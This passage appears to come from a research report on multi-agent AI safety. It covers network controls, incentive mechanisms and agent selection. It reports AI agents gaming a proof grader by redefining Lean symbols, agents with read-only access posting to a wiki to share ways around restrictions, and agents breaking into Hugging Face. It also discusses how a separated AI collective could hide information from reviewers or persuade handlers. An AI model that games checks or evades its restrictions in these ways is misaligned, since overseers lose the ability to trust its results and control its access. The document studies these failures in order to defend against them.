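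Cutting links between agents did not reliably help. In a fully connected Phi-4 population, committed agents placed at random had to make up 29 per cent of the population to overturn the word it normally preferred. When each agent had only four links, they needed 13 per cent. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 17 to 12 per cent. For Llama, it rose from 24 to 31 per cent, and QwQ showed no clear trend.

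Sparse networks can be easier to tip, probably partly because a small minority of the population can be a majority in some neighbourhoods. If 16 per cent of agents are committed, about 12 per cent of agents with four neighbours have at least two committed ones. In a fully connected population, every agent meets committed partners only about 16 per cent of the time. Once a neighbourhood has switched, its members can help convert the next one.

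Network structure occasionally changed which word won, even without an attack. In fully connected populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he", but when each agent had only four partners, "he" won 95 per cent of the time. A simulation whose network differs from the real one could therefore predict the opposite of what happens in deployment.

These effects are large, but they come from a very simple game with two words, played by older models. Real agents can check a claim against evidence, which may make them harder to sway. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, the security analysts were harder to sway when they had an explicit rule.

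### Requiring two confirmations

Lu and colleagues also simulated a new norm spreading among 100 agents that followed written rules. In one version, agents met in pairs, and an agent that met an adopter had a 5 per cent chance of adopting the norm. In another, they met in threes, and an agent adopted the norm only when both of the others already had.

When 5 per cent of agents started with the norm, 91 per cent held it at the end in the pairs version, but only 1.6 per cent in the threes version. The adoption rule changed along with group size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of structure.

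The paper's best-known figure is a jump in adoption from 0.016 to 0.966 when the share of agents who started as adopters rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Both results come from the same structure, groups of three, although the paper's discussion attributes the jump to "interaction geometry alone". The jump shows that a population can have a sharp threshold, here at about 10 per cent. When exactly 10 per cent started as adopters, every run ended with adoption near either 1 or 96 per cent.

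The threshold is still useful for safety. Suppose an agent acts on a surprising claim only after hearing it from two others. If 5 per cent of agents hold a false belief, the chance that two agents chosen at random both hold it is 1 in 400. The protection disappears if one attacker runs both agents, or if both run on the same model and make the same mistake. It also fails quite suddenly as the false belief spreads, so an operator who saw no trouble at 5 per cent should expect more than a little at 15 per cent.

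### Does structure matter more than the model?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that the structure of a group of agents, rather than the size or alignment of its models, determines whether the group is safe. Alignment means how well a model's goals and behaviour match what people want.

In their experiment, four agents judge 5,760 invented credit applications in the roles of a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the first design, they form a chain in which each agent reads all the earlier opinions and the last one decides. The experimenters tried all 24 possible orders. In the second design, the four judge separately, and another agent combines their answers.

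Approval rates depended heavily on the order of the agents in the chain. With a small Llama model, they ranged from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent, and were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. For large models, the paper reports a range of 14 percentage points in one sentence and more than 21 in another, so the size of the effect is unclear. Large models agreed with one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time and almost never corrected an earlier agent, while small ones corrected about 20 per cent of errors. More capable models may therefore make a chain more dependent on its first agent.

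Judging separately removed the effect of order because there was no longer an order. But with the small Llama model, the system approved about 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. With the large Llama model, it approved 75 per cent of the low-score applications and 90 per cent of the high-score ones. The structure was the same, so the difference came from the model, which contradicts the paper's claim about model size.

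Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents' instructions fixed and did not compare a well-aligned model with a badly aligned one, so their results cannot show whether alignment or structure matters more. The experiment had only four agents, with no attackers or competing owners.

Other results suggest that both the model and the structure matter. In fully connected populations playing the naming game, the share of committed agents needed to displace the preferred word ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-4o to 44 per cent for QwQ. Lu and colleagues repeated their norm experiment with 22 language models under identical conditions, and adoption ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost everyone with GPT-5.4. They stress that their measure of structure did not vary between models, but it could hardly have varied, because the experimenters chose who met whom. The position paper is right that testing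 a single model does not certify a group, but neither does testing a structure if its owners later change the model.

### Changing the network

The simplest tool is to allow each agent fewer links. With *T* at 0.05, every agent can have 20 links and the spreading number is 0.95. If a message is convincing enough that *T* is 0.5, three links each bring the number to 1. Cutting links therefore works best against messages that most agents would ignore. The naming game suggests that it can backfire when agents follow their neighbours.

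Limiting which firms' orders each agent could see would not have stopped the excess orders in the component market from growing either. If each purchasing agent saw the orders of only four other firms instead of ninety-nine, it would still order 1.2 times the excess it saw. Total excess orders would still grow by a fifth each week if every firm were watched by the same number of agents. Hiding other firms' orders completely would stop this loop, but no agent would have early warning of a real shortage.

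Protecting the hubs is usually a better use of effort. In the population with ten hubs, a filter that stops four in five of the messages hubs would pass on lowers the growth factor from 1.9 to about 0.8, while the same filter on ten ordinary agents would change almost nothing. Filters do less against committed agents, whose messages look ordinary, so for those agents operators need to control who can become a hub, for instance by requiring a verified identity for any agent with more than a certain number of links. Operators should also avoid creating hubs by accident, as the Minecraft colony's directory may have done by listing Ada first.

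A gateway is a checkpoint that everything passing between two groups of agents must go through. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 20 compartments of 50, and each compartment has ten links to others. With *T* at 0.05, even a message that affects everyone in a compartment spreads from there to an average of 0.5 new compartments. An outbreak then reaches about two compartments in total, or 100 agents. Gateways that catch half of these messages as they cross between compartments would cut that to about 1.3 compartments.

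A drawback of compartments is that they can make outbreaks easier to start. *Properties of highly clustered networks* explains why for disease. In a tightly knit group, a disease has many routes to the same person, so it can spread at a lower *T* than in a loosely connected network. But many of those routes lead to people who are already infected, so the total number infected is smaller. For agents, this means operators should expect more small outbreaks and fewer large ones.

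Quarantine isolates an agent that seems to be affected, which shortens the time it has to affect others. Suppose an affected agent sends one message an hour on each of ten links, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of affecting its recipient. After 24 hours, the chance *T* that the agent has affected a given neighbour is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21 per cent. It therefore affects about 1.9 others through its nine links, excluding the one through which it was affected. If quarantine begins after six hours, *T* is 6 per cent and the agent affects about 0.5 others. To keep the number below 1, the operator has to find and isolate the typical affected agent within about 11 hours.

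A rate limit can have the same effect as quarantine without identifying the infected agents. If each agent may send only one message every four hours on a link, it sends six a day, which gives the same *T* as quarantine after six hours. However, the limit restricts every agent, including the healthy ones.

Quarantine can also come too late. De Marzo and colleagues found that some groups stayed on the attackers' side after the attackers were gone. Magistrali and Shani's groups relapsed when nobody replaced the attackers. An operator should therefore be ready to restore a group from an earlier state and to check its shared files, since agents can keep believing a false document after its author has left. Where agents have many owners, firms may accuse a rival's agent to get it cut off, so a quarantine needs a quick appeal process.

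Staged updates limit how many agents receive a new model, instruction or skill at once. If a faulty update causes visible harm in 1 per cent of agents on the first day, a trial on 10 agents has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it that day, while a trial on 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But some faults appear only when most of the population has the update. Suppose the purchasing agents' maker raises the multiplier from 0.8 to 1.2. When a tenth of the agents have the update, the average multiplier is 0.84 and disturbances still die away. The market becomes unstable only after more than half have the update, and by then the maker may have stopped watching. Simulating the market with every agent updated can reveal this before the first stage.

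### Using different models

A thousand agents that check the same claim seem to offer a lot of protection, but much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent's estimate has an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of *N* estimates then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*.

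The average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be just as informative:

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

A population of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3, independent agents. Ten such agents are already equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, so the other 990 add very little. However many agents are added, the figure cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

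A mix of models can raise that ceiling. If the thousand agents are split equally among three model families, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family and 0.1 between families, they are worth about 6 independent agents. These correlations are illustrative, and the gain is smaller if the families learned from similar data and share many errors. Since most widely used agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, a population of agents from a hundred firms may still depend on the judgement of only three model families.

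Diversity also helps against an instruction that works on only one family. If half of the agents and half of the hubs are immune, the growth factor in the population with ten hubs falls from 1.9 to about 0.95.

But a mixed population can fail in ways that a uniform one does not, as the driving models with different ambulance conventions did. Passaro and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues used only one model in each population, so their results do not show whether mixing models makes a group harder to tip. The case for diversity is strongest when agents check one another's work and weaker when they need to follow the same convention.

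Diversity is also hard to arrange when the agents have many owners. Each firm chooses the model that suits it best, so a hundred firms may all choose the same one. A marketplace could require that the agents checking a large transaction run on at least two model families, which is easier than telling every firm what to buy.

### Separating the members of a collective

Ngo ended *AGIs as collectives* by suggesting that a collective might be safer than a single AGI because people can deploy it in more constrained ways. In September 2020, he then proposed separating the collective's members. The proposal rests on a guess that discovering a scientific theory takes a great deal of intelligence but little contact with the world, while running a website takes much less intelligence but a lot of contact.

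In Ngo's energy example, the whole collective works out the physics of a better power source in near-total isolation, with only short text outputs. Smaller groups of copies then design power plants in closer contact with people, and still smaller groups run the plants from day to day. People can make a collective less capable for a particular job by deploying fewer members and limiting what passes between them, but they can't easily do the same to a single neural network by removing part of it.

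The collective could plan ahead, for example by inventing a plant with a hidden security flaw and sharing the design with every member, so that a small group could later exploit the flaw. Ngo considered taking copies from a version of the collective that had not yet thought about such flaws, but a system that knew enough about people could predict how people would use it. He thought it more promising never to give the full collective detailed information about human society, and to shut down the small groups before they could report back to it. A cloud provider could enforce this by giving customers fewer permissions the more members they rented.

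Ngo called the idea speculative and meant it as an extra layer of security, not the main solution. Commenters objected that a single member might have memorised enough to rebuild something dangerous outside, and could hide that information in output that a human reviewer found harmless. They also objected that competing customers would keep asking for a little more intelligence and a little more access. Another commenter doubted that a member cleverer than a hundred people would be safe even alone. He guessed that there was an 80 per cent chance it would persuade its handlers to give it more freedom.

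Agents that were meant to work alone broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that simpler versions of the scheme may fail. Separating agents requires closing every channel they could use to communicate, including those not designed for it, and closing the open channels may push agents towards hidden ones. Separation is also much better suited to one developer, or a few cloud companies that agree on rules, than to the open internet, where nobody can decide how many agents may work together.

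### The cost of slower communication

A network that stops false messages can also stop true ones. If every agent has four links and *T* is 0.05, a correction dies out as quickly as the rumour it corrects.

Passaro and colleagues measured how much sparse networks slow agreement. QwQ populations with four partners per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to settle on a word as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners per agent, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Fixed partners also caused delay, because neighbours settled on a local word and kept reinforcing it. When the researchers reshuffled partners before every meeting, the ten slowest cases reached agreement in 45 per cent less time. An operator who wants a population to recover quickly might therefore give agents a moderate number of links and change some of them regularly. However, this would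 also spread a malicious instruction beyond its compartment.

Requiring two confirmations has the same drawback, because the first agent to notice a real flaw would convince nobody until a second agent noticed it independently.

Corrections can still get through if they have a higher *T* than ordinary messages. Suppose an operator signs each correction, and agents always read signed messages and usually pass them on, so that *T* is 0.5. If each agent has four links, the correction's spreading number is 1.5, while the rumour's is still 0.15. The operator could also send the correction directly to every agent. Either method makes the signing key extremely valuable to an attacker, who could use it to send malicious instructions through the one channel that every agent trusts. The agents must also check the signatures, which at least one agent in the Hugging Face incident did not do. If many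 firms own the agents, they would first have to agree on who holds the key.

### Network design and the five questions

Designing the network requires knowing who contacts whom, but it often doesn't require access to the agents' internals or the content of their messages. A marketplace or cloud provider can map many of these contacts from its own records, but a single firm sees only its own agents' links and may not know that a service it uses is a hub for everyone else.

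Link limits and gateways work as fast as the agents do, so they can still help in a market with one trade a second. Quarantine is fast only if detection is automatic.

Whether partial adoption is enough depends on who adopts. In the component market, the marketplace could stop publishing the average order without waiting for any firm to change its agent. If most messages pass through ten hubs, their ten owners can protect the whole population. A gateway protects a firm's own agents even if no other firm has one, so a firm has a reason to act first.

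The work of watching links grows more slowly than the work of testing combinations of agents. A thousand agents with four links each have 2,000 links to watch, compared with 499,500 possible pairs. This advantage disappears if every agent can contact every other.

Agents and attackers will adapt to the network. Attackers have good reason to compete for the hubs, and agents may create new hubs or find channels missing from the map. An operator can look for these channels by planting a harmless marked message in one compartment and checking whether it turns up in another.

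## Rules, incentives and enforcement among agents

Mechanism designers try to change what an agent gains by harming others, whereas limiting which agents can reach one another leaves that gain unchanged. The designers take the agents' goals as given and look for rules under which agents pursuing those goals still produce an acceptable result.

### A fine for over-ordering

Suppose two firms' agents buy from a supplier that cannot fill every order. Each agent can order what its firm needs or over-order to be safe. The table shows the firms' weekly profits in thousands of dollars, with firm A's first.

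| | B orders what it needs | B over-orders |
|---|---|---|
| A orders what it needs | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A over-orders | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

A earns more by over-ordering whatever B does: 14 instead of 10 if B doesn't over-order, and 5 instead of 2 if B does. The same is true for B, so both over-order and earn 5, although they could have had 10 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

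Now the marketplace fines every over-order $5,000.

| | B orders what it needs | B over-orders |
|---|---|---|
| A orders what it needs | 10, 10 | 2, 9 |
| A over-orders | 9, 2 | 0, 0 |

Ordering what the firm needs now pays better in both cases. Both agents do it, both firms earn 10, and nobody pays the fine.

This assumes that the marketplace catches every over-order. If it catches a share *q* and wrongly fines a share *w* of honest orders, a fine of *f* thousand dollars works only if

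(*q* − *w*)*f* > 4,

because 4 is the most that an agent can gain by over-ordering. With 30 per cent detection and no mistakes, the fine must exceed $13,333. If the marketplace also fines one honest order in ten, it must exceed $20,000, and honest firms then lose about $2,000 a week to mistakes.

Cooperation can sometimes outlast the rules that produced it. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) added a planning agent that promotes cooperation among learning agents, and in certain games the cooperation lasted after the researchers turned the planner off. The two firms' cooperation would not last, because over-ordering would become profitable again as soon as the fines stopped.

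### Five mechanisms in 1,535 scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave in high-stakes games like this one. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. An outcome counts as good if it gives the two players the highest combined payoff.

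With no mechanism, 15 models reached the good result 61 per cent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the average was 47 per cent, but Claude 4.5 Opus reached it 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent.

Cobben and colleagues then tried five mechanisms on six of the models, whose average share of good results had been 62 per cent. The players could exchange non-binding messages, sign binding contracts, sign contracts with penalties for breaking them, pay each other for particular actions, or take private recommendations from a trusted mediator. All five raised the average share, with contracts helping least (to 65 per cent) and the mediator most (to 93 per cent).

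Contracts and messages made crashes more common in the game of Chicken, which the averages don't show. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 per cent, and messages raised it to 26 per cent. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve, which is sensible if the other driver does swerve. A marketplace that added messaging to help its agents cooperate could therefore make some of their conflicts worse.

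The mediator's result is impressive but probably overstates how well mediators work. Each mechanism was a passage added to the prompt, so the experiment measured how models respond to a description of a mediator. Agents in a real market could find out whether the mediator had any power. In the main results, each model also played against itself. Mixed pairs did 6 points worse before any mechanism was added, and the most cooperative models bore most of that loss.

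The wording of the scenarios also affected the results. Adding the payoffs as numbers reduced good results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by about 11 points. Purchasing agents are given little except numbers, so the 61 per cent may be too high for them.

### Deposits, taxes and a wall around the market

Tomašev and colleagues want to build incentives into the market where agents trade. Before an agent takes on a risky task, its owner would place a deposit with a neutral party. The owner would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Unlike a fine, a deposit still works if the owner disappears or runs out of money. In the two-firm game with 30 per cent detection, the deposit would have to exceed $13,333, more than three times what an agent can gain by over-ordering. Small firms might not be able to spare that much.

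Reputation could serve the same purpose as a deposit and cost less. An agent with a good record would get access to better work and lose that access after a breach of trust. But a reputation worth $20,000 in future profit would deter a $4,000 fraud, not a $50,000 one. It would deter nothing if the owner could start again under a new name, so the proposal requires a verified owner for every agent.

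Taxes would address harm that one agent causes to all the others. If an agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, searches become slower and less accurate for every other agent that uses it. Tomašev and colleagues would charge for each new entry according to how closely it resembles existing ones, so an entry that was 95 per cent redundant would incur a high tax. They add that redundancy is sometimes useful, so somebody has to work out the value of information for each kind of problem. A very small tax on every interaction could also discourage agents from flooding one another with offers.

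Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, though they concede that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

The market would also have circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading automatically when activity looks dangerous. In the component market, a pause would allow time to respond but leave the multiplier at 1.2, so the excess could start growing again when trading resumed.

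The whole system would also be partly sealed off from the outside. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check agents' actions before those actions affected anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a fully sealed agent market useless, but also warns that a crisis in an open one could spread to the real economy. Human checks are hard to sustain at volume. A market with one trade a second makes 86,400 trades a day. If one in a hundred needs a five-minute check, the checks take 72 hours of work a day, or nine people on eight-hour shifts.

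Tomašev and colleagues expect each of these controls to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses. That works if the controls fail for different reasons. If the overseers run on the same few models as the agents they judge, the same trick may work on both.

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated several such controls in groups of five to ten scripted agents. They report that strict rules reduced the group's total welfare by over 40 per cent without making its dealings safer. However, the strict set-up also had different payoffs from the baseline and two more agents, one of them hostile, so the rules may not explain the whole drop.

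Charging agents for the harm they caused reduced welfare from +262 to −67 and left the harmfulness of their dealings unchanged. The agents were scripted and could not respond to the charge, so the result is little evidence of how a tax would affect agents that can. The charge was also very heavy. Under the simulation's formulas, a deal with a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial brings the two parties 0.4 each and does 0.8 of expected harm to others. At the top setting each party pays the full 0.8, so together they pay for the harm twice. The result shows the risk of setting taxes by guesswork, but it is not evidence that taxes fail.

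### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A designer can tell agents the rules or build a system that enforces them. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared the two in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms that sell two products can collude by each specializing in one.

Suppose two firms can each make the same two products. The price of each product is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and production costs nothing. If the firms compete in both markets, each makes about 33 units of each product, sells them at about 33, and earns about 2,222. If each firm instead makes 50 units of one product and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to 50 and each firm earns 2,500. The firms don't need a written agreement, because each can see what the other has stopped making.

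The experiment had three versions: no rules, a ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and published rules that a separate system enforced while the market ran. That system also kept a log that could not be altered. Firms divided the market less under enforcement than in either of the other versions. The finding supports enforcing rules over merely instructing agents, but this market suited enforcement unusually well, because the enforcer could see exactly how much of each product every firm made and had authority over all of them. In a real market, collusion would be harder to identify, since a firm may drop a product simply because its rival makes it better.

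A well-written prompt sometimes works at least as well as enforcement. In Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), an agent holds a confidential file for one company. A specialist at another company would do the job better, but sending the file there requires approval. The study ran each set of rules 384 times.

| Rules | Runs in which the file left improperly |
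|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Code that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Code that checks the original permission | 0 |

Both the detailed prompt and the better code prevented every violation. With the detailed prompt, the agent never tried to send the file. With the better code, it tried in 51 runs and the code blocked it each time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the job properly. The weaker code failed because ordinary changes to the file, such as relabelling it, could change the permission that the code checked, so enforcement depends on records that agents cannot alter. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations.

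Only one agent made decisions in this experiment, so it never saw another agent break the rule and profit.

### Cheating among 100 research agents

On 3 September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set out to study collaboration, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

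In one experiment, 100 agents received 71 mathematical problems, from easy exercises to unsolved questions. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. All ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt "will be detected".

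The grading program only looked for a few forbidden commands, checked that the wording of the problem was unchanged, and confirmed that the file ran without errors. It did not check that the symbols still had their usual meanings. A pupil could prove that 2 + 2 = 5 in the same way, by first declaring that "5" means 4.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck, found that it could redefine symbols, and saved the trick in its notes. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good techniques studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

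Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, lists four groups of agents. Nine per cent cheated without hesitation, 5 per cent refused at first but then joined in, and 24 per cent refused and objected. The other 62 per cent never noticed and kept working on real proofs while the problems disappeared.

The agents that changed their minds had reasons that fit the formula for the fine. One had feared the threat of zero credit, but after watching false proofs pass it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". It had in effect lowered its estimate of *q*, the chance of detection, to roughly zero, and no penalty deters cheating at that value. The prize rule also discouraged honesty. Each problem closed to everyone else as soon as one agent's proof passed, so an honest agent could lose a problem to a cheat that had put in much less effort.

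Agents that objected to the cheating used the same channels as those that cheated. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that they had been swindled, filed complaints and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw on its own test file, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grading program.

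None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints until the run was over, and the agents had no power to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. According to tbreak, the paper attributes this to "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

### Open channels and their limits

According to The Indian Express, Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. They advise against simply cutting agents off from one another, because agents without a legitimate channel may set up a hidden one. They also recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, and ways for agents to settle disputes and help make the rules.

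Other incidents support the first half of this argument. Clark describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were only allowed to read the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The Hugging Face attackers also built their own message board.

There is less evidence for the second half. The DeepMind agents had an open channel, and the cheating spread through it in under half an hour. Because the channel was open, anyone who looked could see the fraud, but 62 per cent of the agents did not notice it. A fair test would compare this group with one that had no library and with one whose complaints reached a person who could act on them.

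Giving agents the power to punish is risky because cheats would have it too. If any 15 agents could have suspended a proof, the 24 objectors could have blocked the false proofs, and the 14 cheats would have been too few to block honest ones. But nobody knew those numbers beforehand, and a threshold of ten would have let both groups block proofs. Among agents with many owners, one owner could also register enough agents to reach any threshold.

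The same split into cheats and objectors appeared in repeated runs, so it was not due to chance. But every run used copies of one model in a setting that one company controlled, and at least one agent guessed that it was in a test, so the share of objectors could be very different elsewhere. In the Hugging Face break-in, a few agents considered warning a human, but none did.

### Laws that agents write themselves

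Paglieri and colleagues want agents to help make the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests whether they can, using GovSim-SelfGovern, an extension of the GovSim fishing game. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. The fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to a limit. After each catch, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program. The system tests the law on a copy of the game, shows the agents the effects, and enacts it if a majority approves.

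When the lake held up to 100 units, the agents could safely take 50 a round and needed only 35. The share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent (21 of 40) without laws to 75 per cent (30 of 40) with them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because after correction for the number of comparisons in the study, a difference this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

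When the lake's limit fell to 56, it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Laws then made almost no difference, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. A group could succeed by voting to remove a member, since Rehm counts removal separately from starvation. Agents often proposed such laws, but when the trial run showed which agent would be removed, only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of laws that limited catches.

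A common fund worked better than harder choices. When the fund started with 100 units, 11 of the 40 groups avoided starvation, ten of them with all five members. This is still a modest success, because the fund could have covered the shortfall of seven units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents only had to fish within the limit and pass a law to share the money.

The most worrying result for safety is that voters were much more likely to pass a harmful law when a trial run didn't show the harm. Rehm tested one law that would remove an agent, changing only when the removal happened. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the removal was immediate and the trial run showed which agent would be removed. It passed 55 per cent of the time when the removal came in a later round, which the trial run didn't show. Showing the voters the full program did not close the gap.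 An agent could therefore get a harmful law passed by delaying the harm. Testing each law on many possible future rounds would expose some of these delayed harms.

Votes were also easy to sway. Adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent, so whoever writes the agents' instructions has a great deal of influence over their laws.

The experiment shows that agents can write workable rules when there is enough for everyone. It did not test whether agents would obey those rules, because the game carried out every law automatically.

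### Whether good rules are enough

Even if enforcement were perfect, the purchasing agents could still face a bad rule. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem has no complete solution. It proves that when contracts cannot distinguish all the situations that matter, no common mechanism can remove all the loss. As a remedy, the paper proposes prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others as well as their own.

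For example, an order for 200 units may come from a firm with a rush job or from one that fears a shortage. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Reason for the order | Gain to the firm | Cost to other firms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush job | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Fear of a shortage | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The marketplace sees only the size of the order. If the two reasons are equally common, allowing large orders produces an average loss of 0.5, and banning them produces 0. Allowing only the rush jobs would produce the best result, an average gain of 1.5. A tax cannot achieve this because the firm gains 5 either way, so a tax below 5 lets both kinds of order through and a tax above 5 stops both. Asking for the reason would not help either, since every firm would claim to have a rush job. But an agent that gave other firms' costs more than five ninths of the weight it gave its own firm's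 would place the order only for the rush job.

The proof shows that a loss exists but not how large it is. In the example, the marketplace could remove most of the loss by asking to see the customer's contract, if checking took little effort.

Firms may not choose such an agent, because each time it holds back, the firm gives up $5,000 while its rivals keep ordering. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues for better rules on similar grounds, since prosocial training or prompting helps only when model providers and users choose to deploy it. In the foundation's experiments, recent models consistently took the selfish option in one-off dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues found much the same when they removed the stories from their Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs.

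A few considerate agents might have more influence than this suggests. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one aligned agent can spread cooperative behaviour to untrained ones just by talking to them, in a repeated team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A useful follow-up would test whether one persuasive selfish agent can spread selfish behaviour in the same way.

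Training may also have to change. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that developers train AI systems as if the rest of the world were fixed, but deploying a system changes how everyone around it behaves. If so, adding cooperation at the end of training will not be enough.

It also matters whom an agent cares about. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face to help their peers were prosocial in a narrow sense, but the results were very bad for Hugging Face. Anderson therefore expects it to be difficult to get agents to cooperate while avoiding the risks of their cooperation.

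Where agents have many owners, rules have to come first, because a marketplace can require a deposit for entry but nobody can make a hundred firms buy considerate agents. Huang and colleagues are right that rules alone will leave gaps, and considerate agents are most valuable in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. The DeepMind objectors noticed a fraud the grading program had missed, and they might have stopped it if they had had a working complaints procedure.

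### Rules and the five questions

Enforcing a rule requires access to the conduct it covers, but usually not to the agents' internals. A marketplace, for example, can impose fines for large orders using only its order book. It would need the firms' own records to tell whether a large order was placed for a rush job or in a panic.

Automatic penalties and circuit breakers can act as fast as the agents trade, but appeals are slower, so making rewards provisional helps. If the DeepMind agents had received credit only after a day's delay, a person would have had time to read the complaints.

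A marketplace can apply a rule to every firm at once, without waiting for 51 of them to volunteer, but firms may move to a market with laxer rules. Careless firms have the most to gain from leaving, but honest ones will also leave if mistaken fines cost them $2,000 a week.

The work of enforcing a rule on individual orders grows with the number of orders, which a computer can manage. Rules against collusion are harder to scale because the enforcer has to search combinations of agents. In some cases the marketplace can avoid this search by tying the price to the total ordered. If the price per unit rose steeply whenever combined orders passed 10,000, every firm would have a reason to order less, and nobody would need to find out who started the rise.

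Agents will look for gaps in any rule, as they did with the grading program and the file's permission. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from the agents, while *Institutional AI* relies on published rules. The marketplace can do both by publishing what it forbids and keeping secret how and when it checks. It should also set limits on results, such as a firm's total purchases over a month, because agents can split an order to stay under a limit on each one.

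## Choosing which agents are copied

Fines and deposits work only if agents respond to them. The firms in the component market could instead change which agents trade there by copying the cautious ones and retiring the rest. This is selective reproduction, and it works for the same reasons as cattle breeding. Variants differ, successors resemble the variants they came from, and some variants leave more successors than others. Whenever all three conditions hold, the traits of the most-copied variants become common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

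A variant's fitness is the average number of copies or successors it leaves, so high fitness does not imply high quality. Suppose the supplier shares out scarce stock in proportion to orders. The agents with the highest multipliers order the most and therefore receive the most. Other firms notice this and switch to the same agents. Each firm's choice is sensible, but together these choices raise the average multiplier in the market.

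### Selection that is already happening

Selection can occur without anyone deliberately breeding agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that users and developers will favour the agents that do their tasks best, though they offer no data on usage. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, describes counterparts to inheritance and selection in AI development. Developers build new models from old ones and reuse their training data, so the new models inherit traits. Models with high benchmark scores attract more use, so more new models are built from them.

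Some agents also choose which of their own habits to keep. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if it changes its own model, memory, tools or design in response to feedback, keeps the changes for later sessions, and decides for itself when to make them. For example, the agent Voyager writes tools and stores them for reuse.

A self-evolving agent can become less safe without an attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent saves the runs that got good feedback and later uses them as a guide. Suppose customers approve of 80 per cent of an agent's careful runs and 90 per cent of the runs in which it skips a check, because those finish sooner. If the agent starts by skipping the check in 10 per cent of runs, about 11 per cent of its saved runs will contain the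 shortcut. If it then skips the check at the rate found in its saved runs, and the cycle repeats, it will be skipping the check more than half the time by the nineteenth round.

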